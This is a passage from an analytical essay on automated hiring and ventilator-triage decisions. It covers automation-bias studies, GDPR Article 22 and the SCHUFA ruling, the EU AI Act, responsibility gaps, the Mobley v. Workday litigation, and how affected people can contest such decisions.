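The experiment is limited because the software never recommended the unqualified candidate, so participants never had to choose between its advice and a clearly better candidate. The researchers also dropped 345 of the 2,300 rounds because the participant had picked the unqualified candidate. Recruiters who have to work with the people they hire might be more careful, although the researchers found no difference in behavior between participants with hiring experience and the rest.

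Little seemed to protect people from the software's influence. Some participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status and resembles tests that companies use in bias training. Taking the test first shifted choices by about 13 per cent towards candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job. But none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, and the analysis did not find that the test made people less likely to follow the software.

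The software's recommendations influenced even participants who called them poor. When the software was completely biased against White candidates, these participants were 44.6 percentage points less likely to choose mostly White candidates for high-status jobs. Recruiters may not notice such an influence. Those interviewed for *Resume-ing Control* (2026) did not recognise how much generative AI shaped their assessments of candidates.

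### Can a different design make people more independent?

Showing people the software's reasons can backfire. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) describes a hiring experiment in which people who saw the AI's reasoning trusted it more but made less use of what only they knew. This is a serious problem for human review, because a reviewer who stops using that knowledge adds little to the software's score.

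A system can also withhold its recommendation and help the person weigh the evidence for each possible answer. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk, 2026) compared such a hypothesis-driven design with designs that lead with a recommendation, using 290 participants. People took an average of 48.5 seconds per decision with the hypothesis-driven design and 28.9 seconds with the basic recommendation, and were about equally accurate with both.

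The designs differed in how much evidence people needed before they said yes. Psychologists measure this threshold separately from the ability to tell cases apart. The threshold began at 1.16 on the scale Benk used, and the three recommendation designs lowered it by 0.19 to 0.34. The hypothesis-driven design did not change it significantly.

This matters for allocation because the right threshold depends on values. A doctor who needs less evidence to call a patient's case hopeless will wrongly give up on more patients, but will also keep fewer ventilators in use for people who can't recover. If the layout of a screen lowers her threshold, she will make more of the first mistake and fewer of the second, and a hospital that checks only her accuracy might not notice.

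More time may help recruiters choose candidates more fairly. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) used data from a real recruitment platform to compare recruiters who searched a CV database by hand, automatic matching, and a combination of the two. The recruiters' own lists were fairer by gender than the automatic ones, and the lists were fairer when recruiters deliberated more. Recruiters who deliberate longer may differ from their colleagues in other ways, so the comparison can't prove that the extra time made the lists fairer.

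Evidence from medicine is more favourable to the software, although it concerns diagnosis rather than allocation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) studied people who assessed pathology images with and without AI advice. The advice generally improved their performance, and automation bias did not seem to be the main way it distorted their judgement. When automation bias did occur, it appeared to do more damage under time pressure. That pressure came from a countdown in the study, whereas in a hospital it usually comes from having too many patients.

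A pathologist can run a second laboratory test to check whether the software misread an image, but a doctor deciding who gets a ventilator has no test for whether it gave too much weight to life-years. The doctor may also have only minutes to think about it. So the pathology results give some reason to let doctors use predictions of survival, but they don't show whether doctors would question a program's choice of patient.

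### When is a score already a decision?

Under European law, whether a decision is restricted can depend on how much human involvement it has. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The law's preamble gives online recruitment without any human intervention as an example. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation or made with the person's explicit consent. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the EU's highest court reads the article as a general prohibition, so it applies even if nobody complains.

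An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by splitting the work, with one company calculating a score and another making the decision. That was the issue in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the estimates to lenders. After failing to get a loan, OQ wanted to know more about the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the lender decided.

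The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed. It held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. In passages quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the Court noted that a poor score led to a refusal "in almost all cases", and said that treating the score as mere preparation would let companies get round Article 22. TLT's *Schufa case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* explains that SCHUFA would then have had no duty under the article to explain its logic, and the bank couldn't have done so because it didn't know the logic.

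The ruling concerned credit, so extending it to job applicants is an inference, but the reasoning fits. If an outside vendor ranks 1,000 applicants and the employer looks only at the top 20, the other 980 are all rejected because of their low rank. That is a tighter link than the one between SCHUFA's scores and the bank's refusals, so the vendor's ranking would probably count as the decision. If the employer runs the software itself, it can't attribute the ranking to another company, and the 980 rejections still look solely automated.

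The employer has a better case for the 20 people on the list. A recruiter who reads all their applications and often prefers the person in 17th place to the one in third isn't drawing strongly on the ranking, but one who nearly always interviews the first five probably is. The Court did not say where the line falls, and a commentary on Mondaq raises the question of what "draws strongly" means in practice. An employer could at least record how often its recruiters depart from the ranking. A low figure would make their independence harder to defend, though it would not prove that they had stopped using their own judgment, since the ranking might be good.

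### What will the AI Act require?

The test under the GDPR is whether a person took part in the decision. The EU's AI Act also regulates what that person must be able to do. Article 14 requires providers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the employer or hospital using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

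Of the four conditions for real review, these rules cover authority most clearly. They set no minimum time per case and don't expressly require that the overseer see the candidates the system filtered out. An employer could train its recruiter and let her reject any recommendation, but still show her only the 20 candidates the system selected.

*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Act treats recruitment software as high-risk, including tools that filter applications or evaluate candidates. A vendor can normally avoid this classification by showing that its system only does preparatory work and doesn't materially influence decisions. That exception doesn't apply to systems that profile people, such as programs that rank applicants by their predicted performance.

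Systems for triaging patients in emergency healthcare are on the high-risk list too. A program that learned from patient records how to prioritise people for ventilators would probably count as one. A program that only applies New York's bands might not, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover software that simply executes rules written by people. Article 14 would then apply only to the program that learned from records, although both could deny a patient a ventilator.

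None of these duties applies to such systems yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in regulated products (Leaseurope, *New application dates high-risk AI system rules*). A triage program built into a medical device could therefore come under the later date. The delay doesn't affect Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018.

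### Does oversight control the software or only excuse it?

Critics say oversight rules make a system look acceptable without giving anyone control over it. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that requiring a human in the loop falls short because people can't adequately spot and correct the system's bias. The article draws on the same kind of experiment as *No Thoughts Just AI*, so it mainly adds an argument rather than new evidence. The worry is still reasonable, because if applicants trust a system more when a person has the last word, an employer benefits from having a reviewer even if she changes nothing.

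Defenders can reply that the experiments test badly designed review. A reviewer with a minute per résumé and no idea where to look will miss a lot, but an employer can tell her which decisions to check first. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) tested a method that ranks decisions by how strongly it estimates bias affected them. Checking the top 5 per cent found 55 per cent of the candidates harmed by bias, compared with 6 per cent for a random check of the same size. If 20 of our 1,000 applicants had been harmed, a reviewer with time for 50 files would find 11 of them instead of about one.

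This is a large improvement, and it reaches people who would never appear in a top 20. But the first 1 per cent of decisions contained half of the harmed candidates and the next 4 per cent added only another twentieth, so finding most of the rest would take far more reading. Because the method looks for bias, it could also miss an applicant whose skills disappeared when the software misread a two-column résumé.

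A reviewer who finds a suspicious case may still handle it badly. *Hiring as Exploration* quotes an older research survey's conclusion that expert judgement is "virtually never better than a mechanical judgment rule" at prediction. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites a study in which managers who made more exceptions ended up with worse hires. An employer that simply urged recruiters to overrule the software more often could make worse choices.

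The defenders' reply works best where there is an error to catch. A reviewer can show that Ines has 38 months of experience rather than 18, or that a patient's missing lung rating hid a failing lung. She can't show in the same way that the software was wrong to rank Maya's originality above Tom's reliability. If she overrules it, she replaces its weighting with her own, and another recruiter may do the opposite for the next pair of candidates. Reviewers can check that part of the decision only if the employer has already decided how much originality counts.

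## Who is accountable for the outcome?

If a recruiter approves a shortlist on which software has ranked Maya above Tom, several people have contributed to Tom's rejection. Asking who is accountable can mean asking who caused the outcome, who deserves blame for it, or who has to explain it and compensate anyone harmed. The answers can differ. If a hospital's IT worker connects the wrong data field and a patient loses her ventilator as a result, he caused the loss but may deserve little blame if nobody had trained him. The hospital may owe the family an explanation and compensation either way.

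At least five parties can be involved:

| Party | In ventilator triage | In hiring | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-writer | A state task force | Usually the employer, within the law | Priorities and exclusions |
| Developer | A research team or software company | The company that trains the model | Training data and objective function |
| Vendor | A medical records company | A company such as Workday | Default settings and what customers can see |
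| Deployer | The hospital | The employer | Whether to use the system, and for which decisions |
| Reviewer | The triage officer or doctor | The recruiter | Single cases, if she has the time and authority |

One organisation often fills several of these roles. The triage column is mostly hypothetical.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that sometimes nobody deserves the blame for what a machine does. On the usual view, people are to blame for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it. The maker of an ordinary machine can meet both conditions, and so can an operator who ignores the manual. But a machine that keeps learning while in use changes its own behaviour in ways that neither the maker nor the operator can predict or fully control. Matthias concluded that blaming them would be unjust, and since the machine can't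 be blamed either, there is a responsibility gap. He thought society would have to live with the gap or give up such machines, and he considered giving them up unrealistic.

Most résumé screeners and proposed triage models fit this description only partly, because their developers usually stop training them before anyone relies on them. A hospital can run a finished model on thousands of old records and see which patients the model would have denied a ventilator.

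A person can also be at fault with less foresight than the argument requires. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading her phone is at fault even if she didn't know which cyclist she would hit. Likewise, a developer may not foresee that a triage model will underestimate a particular patient's chances, but she can foresee that it may underestimate disabled patients' chances if it was trained on records in which they received worse care. Tests can also reveal weights that nobody wrote down, as the experiment at Malt did.

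A narrower gap in responsibility remains. A hospital might choose its data carefully, test for every known fault and still underestimate one patient's chance of survival because of an unusual combination of test results. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for that, just as nobody does when an experienced doctor makes a reasonable prognosis that turns out wrong, so this kind of gap is not unique to software.

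Value-laden decisions also make blame difficult because the options may be on a par. If Maya and Tom are on a par, Tom can't show that he should have won, and nobody wronged him merely by picking Maya. He may still have a complaint about how the laboratory chose. It may never have settled what it meant by "best", or its software may have picked Maya because it processed her résumé second.

A common reply to Matthias is that an employer who can't predict a screener's choices still decides whether to use it, for which jobs and after what tests. Similarly, in many places a dog's owner has to pay for a bite she couldn't have foreseen, because she chose to keep the dog. The philosopher Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), arguing that people hold one another responsible in several ways, some of which remain available when a machine is involved.

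The reply is convincing about who should explain and repair the harm, but less so about blame, because an employer who tested a screener thoroughly has done little wrong even if a hidden fault harms one applicant. The reply also depends on the deployer being able to find out what it is choosing. A small company may have no access to the vendor's tests, and the vendor may not know how the company sets its cut-off. Unless a law or contract already makes one of them answerable for the result, each can truthfully say in its defence that it lacked some of the relevant information.

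### Could a gap be welcome?

John Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), argues that some responsibility gaps are worth having. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which every option sacrifices something morally important and even the best one leaves something to regret. A doctor with one ventilator and three patients who will die without it faces such a choice.

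Danaher describes three ways of coping with tragic choices. People can deceive themselves that the choice was not tragic, pass it to someone else, who then bears the burden, or decide for themselves and live with the guilt. Delegating to a machine reduces this burden because the machine can choose without suffering for it. But this relieves the doctor only if people accept the responsibility gap and don't look for a person to blame after each death.

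One objection is that people still make the tragic choice, only earlier, because someone has to decide how many life-years one life counts for before a program can rank the three patients. Danaher's argument still holds in a weaker form, since setting a number in an office months earlier is probably easier to bear than choosing between people in the next room. But New York's protocol already provides much of that relief without learned software, because a committee chooses instead of the doctor at the bedside. Software might spare the committee too, but a nurse would still have to disconnect the patient.

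A government that ran down its stock of ventilators may deserve blame for the shortage, even if nobody deserves blame for the choice of which patient gets one. Guilt and public anger pressure officials to buy more machines, and a hospital that treats each death as the output of a program may reduce that pressure.

Families usually want to know why the hospital turned their relative away, whether or not they want to punish anyone. This is an objection to using a system that nobody can explain, but not to Danaher's case for relieving staff of blame, because a hospital can do that and still give its reasons.

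His argument that an accountability gap protects people from guilt has little force in hiring. Turning down an applicant like Tom may be unpleasant, but a recruiter hardly needs that protection. Employers would gain the most from the gap, because it would excuse them from checking software they bought to save money.

### Mobley v. Workday

American courts are now considering who is legally responsible for the outcomes of résumé-screening software. The rulings so far on Workday's software concern who may sue, on what grounds, and whether applicants may sue together. No court has found that the software discriminated against anyone.

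Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, filed a charge with the EEOC in June 2021. The agency dismissed it in November 2022, and he sued in federal court in California on 21 February 2023 (Mealey's, *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*, 2025). He sued Workday rather than the employers who had turned him down, and said that all of his 80 to 100 applications to companies using Workday's software had failed. The court dismissed this complaint in January 2024 but allowed him to amend it (Proskauer, *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action*, 2024).

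According to the amended complaint, Mobley applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. The timing suggests that no person read his application, but it doesn't show what rejected him. A knock-out question written by Unum could have rejected him just as fast as a model built by Workday.

In July 2024, Judge Rita F. Lin let the main part of *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024) continue. The federal discrimination laws cover employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that, as a software vendor, it was neither. Lin agreed that Mobley had not plausibly described Workday as an employment agency. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that nothing supported the idea that Workday recruited candidates. But the same laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and Lin held that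 Workday could be an agent if its customers had delegated to it the work of rejecting and advancing applicants. Otherwise, employers and vendors could avoid liability by dividing the work between them.

Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had not alleged that Workday meant employers to use its tools to discriminate. His disparate impact claims remained. At this stage a judge has to assume the facts in the complaint are true, so the ruling established that a vendor can be liable as an agent without deciding whether Workday is.

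She also said that the maker of a spreadsheet would not be liable as an employer's agent if the employer used it to sort applicants by age and refused to interview anyone above a cut-off. Mobley alleged that Workday's software did more than this by "participating in the decision-making process". A vendor is thus more likely to be liable when its software decides something the employer left open than when it only does a calculation the employer specified, though no one has to show that the software understands what it is doing.

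In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 or over and invite them to join his age claim. To belong to this group, a person must have applied since 24 September 2020 and meet three conditions:

- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
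- The result was not a recommendation to hire.
- The employer received that result, or Workday rejected the applicant automatically.

One of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a résumé with those in a job posting and gives a label from "strong" to "low". Lin wrote that a "low" label could count as a denied recommendation, but left the parties to work out whether "good" or "fair" would. Workday objected that employers could switch the tools off, that applicants differed in their qualifications, and that the group could include hundreds of millions of people, since employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period. Lin replied that the same question applied to the whole group, namely whether the system disadvantages older applicants, and that widespread discrimination, if proved, would not justify keeping people from hearing about the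 case.

Preliminary certification requires little evidence, and its only direct effect is that applicants can be sent a notice. Wiggins Childs and Winston Cooks' *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), a press release from Mobley's lawyers, gave 7 March 2026 as the deadline for joining the lawsuit. More than 15,000 people joined, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026).

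Workday also argued that the federal age discrimination law allows disparate impact claims by employees but not by applicants. HR Dive reports that the federal appeals courts for the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits have taken that view, but Lin did not. In July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately (Mealey's, *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit*, 2026). A higher court could still overturn her ruling, which would remove the claim that the 15,000 joined.

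Workday argued that California's discrimination law didn't protect people outside the state who applied for jobs elsewhere. The law firm Duane Morris reports that on 22 June 2026 Lin let the claims under that law proceed because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designed and ran its tools from its California headquarters. She added that under California law an agent is directly liable for its own regulated conduct on an employer's behalf, so Workday can be liable without the plaintiffs proving a case against each customer.

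The same order let a disability claim by Jill Hughes, who has asthma and has survived cancer, proceed. She alleges that screening tools can count medical leave, or a pattern of absence typical of treatment, as a sign of poor health. Lin struck an Asian American plaintiff's race claim and a theory that Workday was liable as an employer for using the procedures in its own hiring, because both went beyond the amendments she had allowed.

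Workday denies the allegations. In ITPro's *'The claims in the suit are false'*, a company spokesperson says that its tools don't make hiring decisions, that they consider only job qualifications, and that customers "maintain full control of their hiring process". Even if this is all true, it doesn't settle the case, because a tool that ignores age can still disadvantage older people, and customers may not use the control they have.

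In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed those classes on 10 November and asked her to break up the age group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on causation.

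It also argues that the plaintiffs reported the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is a good reason not to treat a long run of rejections as proof of bias. But it does little to show whether the features lowered older applicants' chances, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing. Testing that would require comparing applicants' success rates by age, with and without each feature.

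Workday says it tests its products rigorously for bias, but the plaintiffs will not see the results. Lin's court ruled in June that attorney-client privilege protects the data, according to Law360's timeline of *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A company may test more honestly if it knows opponents can't obtain the findings, but here privilege also lets Workday keep the best evidence secret. Lin has set a hearing on both of Workday's requests for 9 March 2027.

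### Discrimination without a right answer

A court could rule on Mobley's claims without deciding who should have got any of the jobs. Disparate impact law goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which the company required a high school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for its better jobs. The requirements excluded Black workers more often, and the company couldn't show that they had anything to do with performance. The Supreme Court held them unlawful without proof of intent. Congress wrote the doctrine into the Civil Rights Act in 1991, and a case about race or sex now has up to three steps:

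1. The applicants show that a particular practice causes a significant difference between groups.
2. The employer has to show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If it succeeds, the applicants can still win by showing that another practice would serve its purposes with less harm, and that it refuses to adopt it.

Suppose a screener deducts points for career breaks and advances 30 per cent of men but only 22 per cent of women. The employer might defend the deduction with records showing that developers with breaks write worse code. Ines and the other applicants might answer that counting total months of experience instead would find equally good developers and halve the gap. The court would compare the two methods without having to decide whether Ines deserved the job more than the person who got it.

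In the 2025 order, Lin explained that the applicant's injury is having to compete on unequal terms. An applicant who wants the court to stop a practice therefore doesn't have to prove that she was qualified or would have been hired. Qualifications become relevant when applicants ask for money, because the court then has to estimate what each of them lost.

Age claims are harder to win because an employer can defend a practice as based on a reasonable factor other than age, and it need not adopt a less harmful alternative. An employer that caps experience at ten years to save on salaries might therefore defeat an age claim if the evidence supports that reason.

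This approach leaves most of the dispute over values to the employer. If a laboratory wants originality more than reliability, a court will ask whether its screener measures originality and whom it excludes, but will seldom ask whether the laboratory should prefer reliability. The approach also doesn't cover arbitrary preferences that harm no protected group, such as a preference for résumés in bullet points. When two screening methods serve different purposes, the third step gives a judge no neutral way to decide whether they are equally good.

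Government enforcement has weakened. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports. The EEOC had earlier supported Mobley in court, citing hiring-algorithm guidance that it later deleted.

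An executive order can't repeal a statute, so private claimants can still sue. They normally have to file a charge with the EEOC first, but Mobley sued after the agency had dismissed his. However, they lose the help of a public body that could investigate employers and pay for experts. *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs told the court the expense and complexity of the case would make individual suits unrealistic. If Lin makes applicants sue individually, most of them probably won't be able to afford to enforce their rights.

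Applicants also have trouble proving that software was involved. *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026) describes two recent decisions which show that an employer can defeat such a claim without the court deciding whether the employer used AI.

### Who answers for a hospital's tools?

In American healthcare, the main duty falls on the deployer. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule from the US Department of Health and Human Services applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools". The definition includes non-automated tools, so a paper triage chart counts as well as a trained model.

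Since May 2025, the rule has also required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use a protected trait as an input and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. These duties would clearly cover a triage program that ranked patients by age band. They might not cover a program based only on SOFA scores, even if its errors fell more heavily on one group, because none of the six organ ratings measures race, age or disability. The rule's general ban on discrimination would still apply.

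In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity but left the section on decision tools in place. Enforcement is less certain, because the executive order applies to health officials too and private patients have fewer options than job applicants. The Supreme Court held in 2001 that individuals can't sue for disparate racial impact under Title VI, the race discrimination law on which Section 1557 draws, and several courts have applied that limit to Section 1557. A Black patient whose hospital used a racially biased score might therefore have to prove intentional discrimination. Disabled patients are in a better position, because they can sue if a hospital's rules deny them meaningful access to care.

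A vendor that doesn't run a federally funded health programme generally has no duty under the Section 1557 rule. A patient with a Section 1557 claim would normally have to sue the hospital, which may know less about the model than the company that built it. Mobley, by contrast, could sue the vendor because employment law covers an employer's agents.

A family could also sue for negligence. The usual test is what a reasonable clinician would have done in the same circumstances, including any shortage. A doctor who followed an official protocol would have good evidence that she acted reasonably. But withdrawing a ventilator from a patient who still has a fair chance of living departs so far from ordinary care that doctors have wanted firmer protection.

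Legislators have sometimes granted legal immunity for triage decisions. The federal PREP Act of 2005 allows the health secretary to grant immunity from most claims over the use of emergency treatments, except for wilful misconduct. The declaration for COVID-19 covered ventilators, and a December 2020 amendment stated that deliberate prioritisation could fall within the immunity, especially if it followed a public health authority's instructions. New York gave hospitals and their staff broad immunity in April 2020, narrowed it that August and repealed it the following April.

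Such laws create something close to the gap that Danaher welcomes, but they do so through a public decision that voters can reverse. They can also leave families without compensation. The federal scheme includes a fund for people whom an emergency treatment seriously injures. A patient who dies because someone else got the ventilator has not been injured by a treatment, so her family would probably get nothing from the fund, and immunity could defeat their claim against the hospital as well. A legislature that wants to spare doctors from blame could avoid this by compensating the families of patients who lose out under an official protocol, without requiring proof of a mistake.

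## How can someone contest a decision that has no agreed right answer?

Compensation without proof of a mistake would help a bereaved family, but it wouldn't let them object to the decision itself. An appeal usually claims that the decision-maker got the answer wrong. For example, a driver can appeal a speeding fine by showing that her car was in a garage that day. Tom can't appeal the laboratory's choice of Maya in this way, because he and the laboratory share no standard by which the choice would be wrong.

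Someone can still dispute how the laboratory reached the decision. A challenge to an allocation decision can have any of five targets, and each needs different evidence.

| Target | What the person claims | Evidence she needs |
|---|---|---|
| The facts | The record about her is wrong or incomplete | The data the system used, and proof of the correct data |
| The application of the rule | Someone, or some program, did not follow the official rule | The rule, and a record of each step in her case |
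| The rule itself | It counts the wrong things or weighs them badly | The reasons for the rule, and its results across many people |
| The authority of whoever set it | This person or body had no right to set it | Laws, contracts and minutes that show who chose what |
| The decision to delegate | Software should not have made this choice | What the software settled, how well anyone tested it, and what a reviewer could change |

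Disputes about the facts or about how the rule was applied have right answers even when the allocation does not. For example, a patient's lung rating is either 2 or 3, and a committee that had to draw lots either drew them or didn't.

A critic can challenge the rule itself without proving that another rule is correct. She can show that the rule may fail at its own aim. New York's protocol, for example, aims to save the most lives, but in Walsh and colleagues' simulation it seemed to move ventilators to patients who were less likely to survive. She can also show that a system's decisions depend on something nobody would defend, such as the order in which it reads two résumés.

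A court can rule on whether a legislature had the authority to set a triage rule without deciding which patients should come first. Germany's Constitutional Court struck down the federal triage provisions in 2025 partly because the federal parliament had lacked the power to enact them. That ground would have applied to any triage criterion parliament had chosen.

Vague instructions make some challenges impossible. If an employer publishes a points table, an applicant can add up her own points and prove a mistake. If the employer tells a language model to pick the best candidate, she has no rule to check the result against. The more discretion a system has, the fewer errors a rejected applicant can prove, so she is left to challenge the instruction or the decision to rely on the model.

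### A ventilator and a job application

Imagine a 68-year-old man who has been on a ventilator for five days in a hospital that follows New York's protocol. His SOFA score is 6, the same as at his previous assessment, so the committee moves him to the blue group. It draws lots among the blue patients and gives his ventilator to a red patient, and his daughter wants to object.

She could first challenge the facts. If yesterday's blood test went into today's score by mistake, and the correct result lowers the score to 5, her father has improved and should not be coded blue. A doctor can check this against her father's chart in minutes. She could also challenge how the rule was applied by asking for proof that the committee drew lots instead of picking the oldest patient.

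She might also object that the rule groups fairly stable patients with people close to death. The New York City simulation is good evidence for this objection, since most of the patients who lost their ventilators in it after a week or more without enough improvement had survived in reality. But researchers needed years to produce this evidence, and she has perhaps an hour to make her case.

She could question the hospital's authority by asking who adopted the protocol, since New York lets hospitals choose whether to follow it. If a program had calculated the score and assigned the colour, she could object to the delegation on the ground that nobody had tested how the program handled missing data.

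Ines, the backend developer with the 14-month career break, can use the same five targets. She applies for a job at midnight and receives a rejection 50 minutes later. If the software dropped her first job when it read her two-column résumé, it made a mistake of fact. If it read both jobs but counted only the 18 months in her current one, it may have misapplied a rule that required three years of experience.

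The employer could reply that it meant unbroken experience. Ines would then have to challenge the rule itself, perhaps by arguing that a career break is weak evidence about skill and that the rule excludes people who cared for a relative. To support that, she would need data about other applicants, which only the employer and its vendor hold. She might also find that counting only unbroken work was the vendor's default setting and that nobody at the company chose it, which would give her a reason to question who had set the rule. Her complaint about delegation would be that no person read her application, although, like Mobley, she can't tell from the speed of the rejection what kind of software was responsible.

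| | Ventilator patient | Job applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Time to object | Minutes or hours | Days or weeks before someone else starts the job; months for a discrimination charge |
| Notice | The family usually learns of the decision, but perhaps not of the software | Often a standard rejection or silence |
| Reversibility | Rarely possible after withdrawal | Often possible until the employer fills the job |
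| Possible remedy at the time | A pause and a new calculation | A fresh review or an interview |
| Possible remedy later | An explanation, compensation, a better rule | Money, a place in the next round, a better screener |

In both cases, a successful appeal may take something from a third person. If the daughter wins, the red patient loses the ventilator, and if Ines gets the last interview slot, another applicant doesn't. Unlike someone reviewing a speeding fine, the reviewer therefore has to consider the claim of a person who may not know about the appeal.

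### What can a family appeal against in a crisis?

An appeal over a ventilator takes time, and the patient waiting for it may die during the review. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 appeals and each review adds 2 percentage points to the waiting patient's risk of death. The delays would cause two deaths on average. If the reviews found five wrong scores, and each correction gave the ventilator to a patient whose chance of survival was 20 points higher, the corrections would prevent one death on average. A quicker check that found the same five errors but added only a quarter of a point to the risk would cause an average of 0.25 deaths and still prevent one.

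This is why crisis protocols tend to allow quick checks of the score but not challenges to the rule behind it. One example is a model policy that Douglas White and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh wrote for hospitals in 2020. A patient who is initially refused critical care may appeal only by claiming that the triage team miscalculated the priority score or misused a tie-breaker. The team then recalculates the score. If the hospital wants to withdraw treatment, the family can make a fuller appeal to a separate review committee, but the committee may not grant an appeal that only objects to the allocation framework.

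New York's Task Force favoured limited appeals at the time of the decision and regular reviews afterwards. The immediate appeals would deal with procedural mistakes, such as a committee overlooking one of the clinical criteria. In both schemes, the daughter could correct her father's blood test but could not argue that he belonged in a different group from dying patients.

These limits are easier to defend if people had a real chance to dispute the rule before the emergency, as Daniels and Sabin's conditions would require. Even then, the people who attend a consultation are seldom those who later need a ventilator. A hospital that first publishes its protocol during a surge has a weaker defence, because patients never had a chance to contest the protocol.

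A review that comes too late to save a patient can still find a fault that affected many people. If a program treated every missing lung rating as normal, the hospital can identify all the patients the program ranked wrongly, tell their families, and correct the fault before the next surge. Reviewers can also compare how different groups were treated. They need records of each score, the program's version and the result of each lottery.

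Such a review is better at checking whether staff followed the rule than whether the rule predicted survival well. The simulations could test the rule only because every patient had received a ventilator. After real rationing, most patients denied a ventilator would be dead, and nobody would know how many of them one would have saved.

### Systems that people could not reasonably endorse

A teacher can object to losing her job without proving that she deserved to keep it. Rubel, Castro and Pham explain how in *Algorithms and Autonomy* (2021). They understand autonomy as people's ability to form their own values and live by them, on terms of cooperation that are also fair to others. Their chapter *What Can Agents Reasonably Endorse?* argues that respect for autonomy forbids using a decision system on people unless it fits principles they could all reasonably endorse.

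Their main example is IMPACT, which Washington, DC, introduced to find and remove ineffective teachers. The city's public schools fired roughly the lowest-scoring 2 per cent of teachers in 2010 and 5 per cent in 2011. Much of a teacher's score came from a value-added model, which is meant to separate the teacher's effect on test results from other influences.

Rubel and his co-authors ask four questions about such a system. The first is how reliable it is. IMPACT was not very reliable, and they cite the American Statistical Association's finding that teachers account for only about 1 to 14 per cent of the variation in test scores. The second is whether people are responsible for what the system measures. Teachers are not responsible for low scores that result from pupils being hungry or homeless. The third is how high the stakes are, since high stakes make both faults worse. A teacher might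 accept an unreliable score as private feedback, but not as a reason to fire her. The fourth is who bears the burden. In Washington it probably fell hardest on teachers in the poorest districts, where minority teachers tended to work.

They conclude that the schools wronged the teachers they fired on this basis. That would include some bad teachers, since a bad teacher has no more reason than a good one to endorse an unreliable test.

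Houston's school district used a similar model and refused to correct coding and clerical errors in teachers' scores, because a correction would have meant rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which would have been expensive and would "change all other teachers' reports". In an allocation, correcting one person's rank can always change someone else's, so an employer with a résumé screener could give the same excuse. It is a poor excuse when people lose their jobs because of the score. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go forward because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

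The test is harder to apply when every option severely burdens someone. Patients are not responsible for how badly their organs are failing, their lives are at stake, and SOFA predicts death only roughly. If all these facts count against a system, no patient could endorse New York's protocol, yet a hospital with too few ventilators has to refuse someone.

Rubel and his co-authors reply that people must compare their own burden with the burdens that other arrangements would put on others, so it can be unreasonable to reject a rule merely because it hurts you. They also accept that a teacher could endorse a system under which she loses her job because the local population has shrunk. A patient could likewise endorse a triage rule that counts a prognosis she can't control.

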